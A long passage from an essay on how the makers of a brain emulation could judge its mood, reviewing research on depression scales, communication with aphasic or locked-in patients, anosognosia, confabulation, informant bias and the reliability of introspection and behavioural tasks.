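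Researchers also disagree about what a score means. A score of 9 indicates a depressive disorder in *WHEDA study* and "moderate depressive symptoms" in *Major Depressive Symptoms Increase 3-Year Mortality Rate in Patients with Mild Dementia*. In *Does Cognitive Stimulation Therapy show similar efficacy in individuals with mild-to-moderate dementia*, it falls between no significant symptoms (below 6) and probable major depression (above 10). Barca, Laks and colleagues, in an abstract for the *IPA 2009 International Meeting (IPA Rio)*, attribute such differences to the populations and countries studied. An emulation would belong to a new population, so researchers could not safely apply any of these cut-offs to it.

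The 19 symptoms may not all belong together either. *Factor Analysis of Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia* (McPherson and Resnick, 2022) analysed the scores of 511 residents of assisted living facilities and dropped three items that had too little in common with the rest.

### Pictures instead of words

Observers can only guess at how someone feels, so researchers have also looked for ways to let people with aphasia report their own feelings. One is the visual analogue scale, a line between two extremes, such as sad and happy, on which people mark how they feel. Some versions add drawn faces for people who have trouble reading the words.

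These scales have had mixed results. In Bennett and colleagues' patients, visual analogue mood scales had a correlation of only 0.36 with a depression questionnaire. *Sensitivity to change of two depression rating scales for stroke patients* compares such a scale with the Aphasic Depression Rating Scale in 49 patients, whom a psychologist also assessed twice, a month apart. According to Rose and colleagues, the researchers doubted the answers of 18 percent of the patients, and the scales tracked changes better without those patients. This is a good reason to check how well an emulation understands a picture scale before trusting the result.

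Barrows and Thomas, in *Assessment of mood in aphasia following stroke*, replaced the drawings with photographs that change as the user moves a slider. One scale runs from a miserable face to a satisfied one, and another from a frightened face to a calm one. The user stops when the face matches their mood over the past week. Forty-six stroke survivors completed seven such scales, once without any words and once with only words. The correlation between the two versions was 0.59 on the first attempt and 0.76 on the second, so people apparently needed some practice with the faces.

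The average sensitivity was 85 percent and the average specificity 77 percent, measured against a standard questionnaire. But the team chose the best cut-offs using the same people it tested, which tends to overstate a scale's accuracy. Only 11 of the 46 participants had aphasia because, Barrows and Thomas explain, they needed people who could complete the questionnaire. The study therefore shows that faces can replace words for people who can use both, but it doesn't establish how well faces work for people who can no longer use the words.

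An emulation's bias in reading faces could also distort its answers. If it feels sad and also sees neutral faces as sad, it might stop the slider at a neutral face, because that face looks as sad as it feels. Its score would then look normal, so the same bias that counts as evidence of low mood on the face task would hide low mood here. Testers could check for this by asking the emulation to sort the faces before it uses them to describe itself.

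Another picture scale, the Depression Intensity Scale Circles, uses no faces. It shows six circles with increasing amounts of dark shading, and the patient points to the one that matches how depressed they feel. In 114 rehabilitation patients, scores correlated at 0.66 with a standard depression questionnaire. The scale was designed for people with severe cognitive problems, but the study tested it on patients who could complete the questionnaire. Someone also has to explain what the shading means, which may be harder than explaining a sad face.

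The newest approach is to ask people several times a day how they feel at that moment. For *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* (2026), researchers held focus groups with 15 people with aphasia, 13 care partners and 13 speech-language pathologists. They settled on six feelings (determined, proud, interested, sad, angry, and like a failure), each with a picture, and participants thought three or four ratings a day were manageable. The researchers have not yet shown that the ratings identify depression. For an emulation with a poor memory, frequent short questions would make more sense than one long questionnaire about the past two weeks.

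### Testing a yes-or-no channel

If pictures fail, the tester may have only a yes-or-no signal, such as looking up for yes and down for no. But according to Rose and colleagues, Laska and colleagues found that 26 of 89 stroke patients could not reliably answer yes or no, so the tester should test the signal on questions with known answers before asking about mood.

Twenty questions make a reasonable test. A guesser would get 10 right on average and would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time:

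chance of 15 or more = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.021

The numbers in brackets are the ways of getting exactly 15, 16 and so on up to 20 answers right. With a pass mark of 14, someone guessing would pass nearly 6 percent of the time.

The right answer should be "yes" for ten of the questions and "no" for the other ten. If it were "yes" for 15 of them, an emulation that always signalled yes would pass without understanding any of them. The simplest way to balance the test is to ask about each fact twice, once with "yes" as the right answer and once with "no", such as "Is this a cup?" and "Is this a shoe?" while showing a cup. The tester should mix up the order and avoid negatives such as "Is this not a cup?", which are hard for people with aphasia and have no clear yes-or-no answer.

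A very low score is also informative, because getting five or fewer right is as unlikely by chance as getting 15 or more. An emulation that scored three would probably understand the questions but have yes and no reversed. A fault in the link to its simulated eyes could cause this. The tester could swap the meanings of yes and no and repeat the test with new questions.

Repeating a successful test also matters, especially if the makers have tried several signals. If they tried ten with an emulation that was only guessing, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one would pass, but only about a 1 in 2,300 chance that a particular signal would pass two separate tests.

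The person who reads the signals should not know the right answers, since they could easily mistake a faint eye movement for the expected one. Some of the questions with known answers should be as hard as those about mood, because recognising a cup takes much less language than judging whether one has felt worse than usual this week. For example, the tester could ask whether the original visited one relative more often than another, if the family knows the answer and the emulation seems to remember its past.

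An emulation can pass and still give wrong answers about its mood. If its signals were right 80 percent of the time, it would pass about four times in five, but one in five of its answers about mood would be wrong. If the errors were independent, asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer would raise the accuracy to 94 percent. Repetition would not help if the emulation had misunderstood the question, so the tester should vary the wording.

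Reversed wording can expose habitual yes-saying in the mood questions too. An emulation that signals yes to both "Do you feel sad?" and "Do you feel cheerful?" has probably not understood or is answering out of habit, though mixed feelings are possible. Two "no" answers are easier to believe, because someone can feel neither. Mixing a few questions with known answers into every session would also help, since an emulation that passed in one session might be confused in the next.

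### Answers from brain activity

Some patients who seem unresponsive can follow instructions in their heads. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, Monti and colleagues (2010) scanned 54 patients while asking them to imagine playing tennis or moving around a familiar place. The two tasks activate different parts of the brain, and five patients produced the right activity on request. One of them then answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one task for yes and the other for no, although doctors had been unable to communicate with that patient at the bedside.

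This ability turned out to be fairly common. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from 353 adults at six centres who were tested with brain scans, scalp recordings of electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 percent) showed brain activity that followed them. The rate varied from 2 to 45 percent between centres, which differed in their patients and methods, so 25 percent is only a rough guide.

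A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and detected command following in the brain activity of only 43 (38 percent). The tasks require minutes of sustained attention, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, the tennis task detected command following in nine of ten healthy people but in none of the three patients who had followed commands at the bedside.

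Suppose an emulation's makers thought there was a 50 percent chance that it could follow commands. If a test detected 38 percent of those who could and never gave a false alarm, a negative result would lower that chance only to 38 percent, which is too high to conclude that nobody was there to ask.

An emulation's makers would have a big advantage, because they could record the simulated neurons directly, without a scanner. But a brain scan of the original person would not show them exactly what to look for, because it measures changes in blood flow. They would have to work out which pattern of simulated firing would have caused those changes. It might be easier to learn the pattern from the emulation itself, by asking it many times to imagine playing tennis or walking through its old home.

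However, the emulation's activity might differ just because it heard different words. The tester can avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions and giving the same instruction every time, to imagine tennis for yes and the walk for no. Only the answer to the question then determines which activity is correct. Twenty questions with known answers would test this channel as they would any other.

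If an emulation can follow a command, its makers have a reason to ask about its mood, which command-following doesn't reveal, and to avoid treating it as unconscious in the meantime. They would have to ask sparingly, because imagining tennis for minutes at a time tires patients and might tire an emulation.

### What observers assume about silent people

People with locked-in syndrome can be happy, although many healthy people imagine that life with it must be unbearable. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their own well-being. The scale ran from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the paralysis. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 (72 percent) gave a rating of 0 or above, which the team counted as happy, and half of these gave at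 least +3. The median rating among the 18 unhappy people was −4.

The true share of happy people may well be lower. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and others skipped questions. If everyone missing from the analysis had been unhappy, only 28 percent of those invited would have been happy. Helpers also passed on the answers, and patients may not have wanted to upset the people they depended on. More than half of the patients had recovered some speech, which was linked to happiness. Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, which is hard to explain if their scores are taken literally.

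Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Bruno and colleagues think people gradually adapt, but point out that unhappy patients may die sooner. If adaptation is the reason, an emulation that felt terrible in its first weeks might later feel much better without any repair to its software.

Bruno and colleagues did not ask observers to rate their patients, but Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) did in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*. They interviewed 19 Polish patients who were locked in because of motor neurone disease. Most answered by eye-tracking or blinking, and an interview took three to four hours. About a quarter had clinically relevant depression. Caregivers, mostly close relatives who lived with the patients, also predicted the patients' answers. On average, they predicted more depression than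 the patients reported.

Observers can also err in the other direction. *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 locked-in patients with their partners. On average, the partners judged the patients' quality of life about right, but they were often far off for individual patients. On a scale from 0 to 100, they guessed too low for eight patients, whose median score was 78, and too high for six, whose median was 45.

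Some of this pattern would appear even if the partners guessed at random, because it is hard to guess too high for a patient near the top of the scale. It is still worrying that the patients whose partners overestimated how well they were doing tended to be the unhappiest. Pain can also go unnoticed. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff.

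People watching a silent emulation would probably bring strong expectations of their own. A relative who would hate to live without a body might take its pauses as signs of misery, while an engineer who had spent years on the project might see contentment. If the emulation can still communicate in some way, its own answers should usually count for more than either impression, unless there is reason to think it misjudges its own state.

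### Signs of mood in a simulated body

When an emulation has no working way to communicate, its makers would have to judge its mood from behaviour. The observer scales depend heavily on crying, facial expression, sleep, meals and movement, which an emulation could show only as well as its simulated body allowed. If that body had no tear glands and its face barely moved, a rater could not record weeping or sad looks, and the emulation would seem well however it felt. A fault in the face could also cause a fixed frown unrelated to mood.

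The makers could check the accuracy of the on-screen face by comparing its expression with the signals the emulated brain sends to its facial muscles. If the signals call for a frown but the face stays blank, the rater could use the signals instead. The makers should also record the raw signals before tuning the link between brain and body, since the tuning itself could produce natural-looking smiles.

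Raters could put more weight on behaviour that needs little from the body, such as whether the emulation turns towards a visitor, how long it lets a favourite piece of music play, or whether it explores a new room. These are only candidate signs of mood, since an emulation with a fault in its dopamine system might ignore visitors without feeling sad.

Ideally, the same relative would have rated the original on the same list of behaviours for several months before the scan, including some bad weeks. Comparing those ratings with what the original said at the time would show how well the relative judged the original's mood. A second rater could watch recordings without knowing when the makers had changed the emulation's treatment or surroundings, so that hopes for the treatment did not bias the ratings.

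## When an emulation may misjudge its own mood

An emulation that spoke fluently would not need picture scales or yes-or-no signals to report its mood, but it could still be wrong about how it felt. It might not notice a low mood, or it might mistake it for something else, such as tiredness. It might also explain its mood confidently even though the parts of its brain that produced the explanation had no access to the real cause. People make all of these mistakes, including some people without brain damage.

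### Not noticing a low mood

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit or illness after brain damage. In the classic cases, a stroke paralyses one side of someone's body and the person does not realise it. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) notes that some patients even claim to have clapped their hands. Researchers more often find the condition after damage to the right side of the brain. Speech depends mainly on the left side, so many of these patients can sound sensible.

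*Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies in which 33 to 58 percent of stroke patients were unaware of their movement problems, and others in which 20 to 44 percent were, depending on the time since the injury. The unawareness often goes away within three months. An emulation might recover in the same way, but presumably only if its makers modelled how connections change with experience.

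According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, some stroke patients deny their paralysis but act as if they know about it, and others recognise it only when they try to move. An emulation might likewise insist that it still loves music but never play any. It might answer more accurately if the tester asked just after it had listened to some.

*The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to measure anosognosia. A clinician can interview the patient and a relative and rate the patient's awareness. Researchers can give the patient and the relative the same questionnaire and measure the difference between their answers. They can also ask patients to estimate their own score on a test, then compare the estimate with the actual score.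 Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's dementia have anosognosia range from 20 to 80 percent, probably in part because the methods differ so much.

*Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* uses the gap method. The patient and a relative separately answer 15 yes-or-no questions about the patient's everyday difficulties, and the researchers count the answers that differ. If the relative reported ten difficulties and the patient reported only three of them, the score would be seven. This method treats the relative's answers as correct.

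Comparing estimates with test results avoids that assumption, so it would be the best way to check whether an emulation knew about its memory problems. It won't work for mood, because no test gives a correct answer to compare the estimate with. Even among visible disabilities, researchers more often study unawareness of the obvious ones. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* found 15 studies of unawareness of paralysis but only seven of unawareness of neglect (ignoring one side of space), probably because an examiner can see paralysis at once.

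The tester also could not judge an emulation's awareness of its mood from its awareness of other faults. Gallingani and colleagues cite evidence that patients who are unaware of their disease also tend to be unaware of their apathy, but not of their depressive symptoms. An emulation might therefore describe its memory gaps accurately but miss its own low mood, or the reverse.

Most studies in Gallingani and colleagues' review found less depression in Alzheimer's patients who were less aware of their condition. Knowing about the illness may be depressing, or depression may make people judge their own abilities harshly. But unaware patients may also fail to notice or mention that they are depressed. In a study of 47 patients by Verhülsdonk and colleagues, relatives reported more depression in the less aware patients, but the patients' own answers showed no such link. If an emulation knew little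 about its faults and scored low for depression, its makers could not tell whether it was contented or had missed its own distress.

Complete denial of low mood seems to be rare, at least in Alzheimer's disease. For *The Specificity of Depressive Symptoms in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, a team in Buenos Aires had 233 patients and their caregivers separately complete the same ratings. Caregivers rated 92 patients at 2 or more out of 4 for depressed mood on the Hamilton scale, but only 42 of those patients rated themselves that high. Yet only three (3 percent) of the patients the team diagnosed with depression from the caregivers' information denied having a depressed mood. The team concluded that patients can give valid information about their mood but may underrate how bad it is. Most of the patients had mild or moderate dementia, and a badly damaged emulation might do worse.

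### Giving a feeling the wrong name

Alexithymia is a lasting difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. People with it usually pay more attention to outside events than to inner ones, and they may have trouble telling an emotion from a bodily sensation. Researchers mostly measure it with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, on which people rate 20 statements about themselves from 1 to 5.

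People with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying and describing their feelings, tend to score higher than others on depression questionnaires, though one might expect them to score low because they can't recognise their own sadness. *The effect of alexithymia on depression* (Liu, He and Hou, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 23,085 people and found a correlation of 0.455 between alexithymia and depression, so the two share about a fifth of their variation. The correlation was 0.411 for difficulty identifying feelings, 0.331 for difficulty describing them, and only 0.120 for the habit of attending to outside events rather than feelings.

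The title refers to an effect, but these correlations cannot establish causation. Alexithymia might lead to depression, since it is hard to deal with a feeling one can't identify. Depression might also make feelings harder to identify. Patients' alexithymia scores usually fall a little as their symptoms improve, although those who scored highest before treatment still tend to score highest afterwards.

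Both questionnaires may simply measure general distress. Some researchers who analysed total scores for each part of the Toronto scale found that its items on identifying feelings group with distress. Bagby, Mortezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale*, found no such overlap in 681 American adults. Bagby helped to develop the scale, so a replication by others would be welcome. *Alexithymia Components Are Differentially Related to Explicit Negative Affect* reported that, in 241 people, difficulty identifying feelings correlated with self-reported depression and anxiety but almost not at all (0.03) with an indirect test of negative emotion. However, Liu and colleagues found nearly the same correlation with depression (0.447) in the four studies that used the clinician-rated Hamilton scale. This is some evidence that the correlation is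 not just a result of using questionnaires, though clinicians also depend on what patients tell them.

The scale is flawed for this purpose because people with poor insight into their feelings have to rate their own insight. In *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization* (Bagby, Zito and colleagues, 2025), 211 students rated their own alexithymia, and a friend or relative of each student rated it too. The students gave themselves lower scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed poorly. The researchers see this as a lack of self-awareness. But these were ordinary students, and their friends and relatives may have been unable to see feelings that the students knew about. Those who were closer to the student, or saw the student more often, did not agree with the student any better.

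An emulation might have an extra reason to mislabel its feelings. People probably recognise sadness or fear partly from a heavy chest or a racing heart, and a crude simulated body might supply neither. The emulation might then describe a low mood as boredom or a software fault. Specific questions would probably help, such as whether it had looked forward to anything that day. The person being scanned should also take the Toronto scale beforehand, because an emulation of someone who could never name their feelings presumably couldn't either.

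### Confident explanations without access to the cause

To confabulate is to answer a question without having access to the answer or intending to deceive. Striking examples come from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which a split-brain patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When the experimenter asked him to point to a matching card, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, but when the experimenter asked him why he had chosen those cards, he said without hesitation that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *A little history goes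 a long way* recounts another experiment, in which researchers showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Healthy people do this too. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

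In the first choice-blindness experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. They reported the swap on only 13 percent of these trials, and on most of the others they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* adds evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without reporting them, so they may detect more than 13 percent. Forgetting is not enough to explain the missed swaps, because in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people could recall their original choices fairly accurately but had failed to notice that someone had altered them.

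Confidence is a poor guide to whether such an explanation is true. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) found that people were confident in made-up accounts when they had only weak internal evidence for their decisions.

These experiments mostly concern people's explanations for their actions and choices, not their reports of feeling bad. The split-brain patient was wrong about why he stood up but right that he was standing. If an emulation said that it was miserable because its room was too quiet, its makers should take the misery seriously but treat its explanation as a guess. They could make the room livelier and ask again how it felt. The cause might be an error in the serotonin model, which the emulation could not perceive, or a missing connection between the areas that produce mood and those that produce speech.

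In studies of choice blindness, false feedback has shifted people's stated preferences and even their political attitudes, so an emulation might accept and defend a mood rating it never gave. The tester should therefore get a new answer from the emulation before reading out its earlier answers or the original's.

### Relatives can see too much depression, or too little

The gap between a patient's and a relative's scores measures anosognosia only if the relative is right. Suppose an emulation scored 4 out of 15 on a depression questionnaire and its sister, answering on its behalf, gave it 8. The gap would be 4 points whether the emulation had missed half of its symptoms or its sister had imagined half of the ones she reported.

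Relatives of people with dementia usually report more depression than the patients do. For *Differences between patient and family assessments of depression in Alzheimer's disease* (1989), Mackenzie, Robiner and Knopman separately interviewed 36 patients and their families about the diagnostic criteria for depression. They found that 14 percent of the patients were depressed by their own accounts and 50 percent by their families' accounts. The families reported more loss of interest, irritability, fatigue and feelings of worthlessness than the patients did. Apathy and tiredness are common in dementia without depression, so the families may have been describing real changes but mistaking their cause.

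The gap is smaller in milder cases. In *Caregiver rating bias in mild cognitive impairment and mild Alzheimer’s disease*, Pfeifer, Drobetz and colleagues (2013) gave the same 15-question depression scale to 101 patients and their caregivers. On average, the patients rated themselves at 3.4 and their caregivers rated them at 4.4. But the gaps varied a lot from pair to pair. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the patients rated themselves as more depressed than their caregivers did.

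Caregivers' own distress may raise their ratings, though the evidence for depression is mixed. Pfeifer and colleagues found that more burdened caregivers disagreed more with patients about apathy, daily functioning and quality of life. They did not find this for depression, although they cite four earlier studies that linked burden to caregivers' depression ratings or to the gap between caregivers' and patients' ratings. Few caregivers in their study were heavily burdened, and only 4 percent scored above the cut-off for depression, so the study may have had little chance of detecting an effect. *Depression in Alzheimer patients* (1993) compared 31 patients with their caregivers and found that the caregivers' ratings were unrelated to the caregivers' own depression. It is also hard to tell whether burden raises the ratings, because looking after someone who really is depressed is a burden.

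Observers can miss distress as well. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Depression in People With Advanced Dementia*, patients and observers rated the patient's state at the same moments and agreed 73 percent of the time. They disagreed about sadness 21 times, and in 12 of those cases the patient reported sadness where the observer saw none. They disagreed about anxiety 27 times, and in 21 of those cases the patient reported anxiety where the observer saw none. A calm face is weak evidence that someone feels calm, although observers sometimes doubted whether the patient had understood the question, and they may have been right.

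Asking staff who know the person well does not solve the problem. *Concordance of self- and informant-rated depressive symptoms in nursing home residents* (O’Sullivan, Schweighart and colleagues, 2022) compared residents' own answers with those of nurses who worked with them regularly. Agreement was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The nurses' screening questions asked whether the resident seemed sad, spoke of being sad, or cried, so they could easily miss a resident who felt worthless but didn't say so. Loss of interest may be especially hard for others to see. In *Self-, collateral- and clinician assessment of depression in persons with cognitive impairment*, the odds of a disagreement were nearly four times as high when the person reported loss of interest, though the margin of error was wide (1.3 to 11.2 times).

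### Who could be an informant for an emulation

Family and old friends would know best what was normal for the original, but they would also expect that person back. A widow might be so relieved to hear her husband's voice that she overlooked his despair. She might also be grieving, if she regarded the emulation as a copy and her husband as dead. Nobody has studied informants in this position, and the nearest evidence comes from dementia. *Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013) found in 175 pairs of patients and caregivers that the caregivers partly projected their own quality of life onto the patient.

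Engineers would see the emulation most often, but they might attribute any complaint to a bug. A clinician who had never met the original would be more detached, but would not know whether the original had always been gloomy. It would probably be best to ask at least one informant who knew the original and one who did not about specific events, such as whether the emulation had started a conversation that day.

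The makers could also check the informants for bias. Each could fill in a questionnaire about their own mood whenever they rated the emulation, and all of them could rate the same recordings of several living people. If the sister scored everyone two points higher than the other raters, the makers would have reason to suspect that her ratings of the emulation were also too high. This would not detect a bias she had only towards her brother.

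### Reasons to give a false answer

An emulation could know exactly how it felt and still not say so. Some evidence suggests that people adjust their answers when a lot depends on them. In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, a set of interviews about mental health assessments in the UK, some young people admitted raising their questionnaire scores because they feared not qualifying for help otherwise. One had put about 10 for every question. Some lowered their scores on questions about risk. These interviews cannot show how common this is.

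An emulation would depend on its makers far more than a patient depends on a clinic. The motives in the table and the remedies are both inferences from that dependence.

| Possible reason | How the answer might shift | What the makers could do |
|---|---|---|
| It fears that they will switch it off or replace it if it seems faulty | Better than it feels | Promise that no answer about mood will lead to this, and keep the promise |
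| It fears that treatment would alter its personality | Better than it feels | Explain each treatment and ask for consent |
| It wants to please them or reassure its family | Better than it feels | Have someone outside the project ask in private |
| It wants more visits or a pleasanter room | Worse than it feels | Provide these whatever its score |
| It wants to be switched off and thinks only misery will persuade them | Worse than it feels | Discuss this wish separately from the mood rating |
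| Someone has edited its speech but not its mood | Either way, depending on the edit | Keep a log of edits, and also ask by a route that the edit did not touch |

Speech edits are the most worrying of these, because the emulation might not know about them. Suppose engineers tuned its language system to stop it from shouting at night. The shouting would end, but the distress behind it might continue. If the emulation heard itself speaking calmly, it might conclude that it was calm, much as the split-brain patient made sense of his own behaviour. The makers should therefore avoid changing anything connected with speech during a series of mood interviews.

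The makers would have motives too, since they would be relieved to hear that the emulation was well. They could be tempted to call a complaint manipulative and accept a cheerful answer without question. But someone with a reason to exaggerate may still be suffering. The young people who raised their scores did so partly because they thought the questionnaires didn't reflect how bad they felt.

### How much authority first-person reports have

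Philosophers disagree about how far people can trust introspection, the ability to observe one's own mind. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are "prone to gross error" about their current experience even when they reflect on it carefully. For example, they find it hard to decide whether an emotion consists entirely of bodily feelings, or whether all joy has something in common. A review of his later book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*, points out that introspection could fail by producing false beliefs or by producing no firm beliefs, and that the book stresses ignorance when it discusses emotion. An emulation that said "I don't know how I feel" might therefore be giving an honest and ordinary answer.

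Schwitzgebel (2016), discussing his critic Rik Peels, lists some of the evidence against the reliability of introspection. What people report about an experience can depend heavily on whether they press a button or speak. Cultures differ in whether people think they dream in colour. People who report vivid mental images do little better at tasks that seem to require them, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Peels holds that introspection is a reliable source of knowledge despite this evidence.

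Other replies concede more. Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, finds the case for general pessimism unconvincing but accepts that some states are harder to introspect than others. Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants that people are prone to ignorance and error but disputes how much this damages theories of knowledge that start from one's own mind. *Calibrating Introspection* defends a moderate scepticism, arguing that rejecting introspection wholesale is not credible and that we should work out what we can and cannot learn from it.

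The moderate view seems the most useful for mood. Most of the examples above concern the fine details of experience, while depression scales use cruder questions, such as whether someone has felt miserable on most days. The answers to these questions also agree with some outside checks. Most residents in O'Sullivan and colleagues' study had moderately severe dementia, yet nurses rated quality of life lower for those who reported more depression. The nurses' ratings of depression, taken alone, had no detectable link with the quality of life that residents reported.

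Reading the emulation's mood from its simulated neurons would not let the makers avoid the dispute, because this method also depends on first-person reports. Researchers can identify a brain pattern as a sign of low mood only by finding it in people who say they feel low, or whom a clinician has diagnosed largely from what they say. Even Schwitzgebel, in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), calls himself a "despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection, whose real foes are those who think they have a far better route to what they want to know.

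Before the scan, the original could rate each mood both aloud and by pressing a key, on many different days. If the two ratings nearly always matched for the original but often differed for the emulation, its makers would have good reason to suspect a fault in one of the ways it reports its mood.

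## Combining task scores with self-report

An emulation might report that it feels fine but keep choosing the smaller reward whenever a tone is unclear. Its makers would have to decide how much weight to give its choices relative to its self-report. The best available evidence on this comes from people who can both do the tasks and describe their moods.

### How well tasks and questionnaires agree

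In much of psychology, task scores and questionnaire scores correlate weakly. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) cites large studies and meta-analyses that compared the two for the same trait. The average correlations for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity ranged from 0 to 0.20. The correlation of −0.13 that Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues found between high-reward choices and depression scores is therefore typical in size.

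Dang and colleagues give two reasons why task scores and self-reports can differ. Many tasks measure individuals unreliably, and tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task records how people respond to unusual stimuli for a few minutes, usually while trying their best. Questionnaire answers describe how people behave in ordinary life and depend on how they see themselves. For example, people with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as less empathetic. They seem able to empathise but not inclined to. An emulation might likewise work hard for music during a test but never choose to listen to any afterwards.

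Task scores and self-reports also cover different periods, as *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out. In that study, performance on a task that requires people to stop a movement was mostly unrelated to scores on questionnaires about apathy and impulsiveness, one of which covered the previous four weeks. A tester could reduce this mismatch by asking the emulation, just before each task, how it feels at that moment.

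Task scores and self-reports agree little better for anhedonia. In *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation*, Slaney, Perkins and colleagues (2023) had 380 volunteers fill in the Snaith-Hamilton scale online, then invited people from the top and bottom quarters to do three tasks. In one, people chose between 30 easy button presses for 50p and 98 presses with the little finger for up to £2. The high-anhedonia group chose the hard option 29 percent of the time and the low-anhedonia group 36 percent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant without one unusual participant. The high-anhedonia group also needed a higher concentration of sugar in water to taste it. On the third task, the joystick game mentioned earlier, the two groups pushed equally hard.

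Scores on the button-pressing and sugar tasks were unrelated (a correlation of −0.02). Slaney and colleagues suggest that anhedonia may take different forms in different people. If so, an emulation could pass one of these tests and still have lost much of its interest or pleasure. The questionnaire results were not very stable. Of the 101 people who came to the laboratory, only 66 still belonged in their original group when they filled in the questionnaire again.

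In a newer study, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) screened 1,000 people with two anhedonia scales and tested 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with little or none. Over 200 trials, participants chose between three options whose chances of a win and of a loss drifted. The team used a learning model to estimate how strongly people responded to wins and losses and how fast they learned from each. None of the four estimates differed reliably between the groups, and the data were three to six times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

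The study could have missed a standardized difference smaller than about 0.4. Its task measures how well people keep up with changing odds, whereas the probabilistic reward task measures a bias towards one answer, so the result does not contradict the findings on response bias. But it shows that people can report little pleasure in life and still pursue rewards as efficiently as anyone else. If an emulation did well on a task like this, its makers should not doubt its complaint that it enjoyed nothing for that reason alone.

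### Strong effects and poor measures of individuals

A task can produce the same result in almost everyone and still measure differences between people poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested this in *The reliability paradox* by having 154 students each do three or four of seven classic tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name a word's colour if the word spells a different colour. The main measures had test-retest reliabilities from 0 to 0.82, and most were below 0.7. An impulsiveness questionnaire given to the same students had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91.

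Students who were shown large letters made up of small ones identified the large letter faster than the small ones, by a similar average margin in both sessions. But the reliability of this advantage was zero, so a student's score in the first session did not predict how they would compare with other students in the second.

The explanation lies in how researchers calculate reliability:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from error)

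Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 80 milliseconds on average, and the measurement error in both has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In the first task, true slowing varies little between people, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, so the reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. In the second, true slowing has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, so the reliability is 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400), or 0.8. An experimenter would prefer the first task, because nearly everyone shows the effect and a small study can detect it, but someone assessing a single patient would need the second.

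Researchers developed the judgement bias task to compare groups of animals kept in different conditions. Such comparisons are easier when the animals within each group behave alike, so the task's success with groups does not guarantee that it can measure the mood of one emulation.

### Correcting for unreliability

Error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Researchers can estimate how strong the correlation would be without the error:

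corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the task × reliability of the questionnaire)

The judgement bias task had an observed correlation of −0.13 with depression scores, and Pike and colleagues found that its test-retest reliability was 0.49. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, a reasonable guess, the correlation corrected for measurement error is −0.13 ÷ √(0.49 × 0.8), or about −0.21. The correction raises the shared variance from less than 2 percent to about 4 percent.

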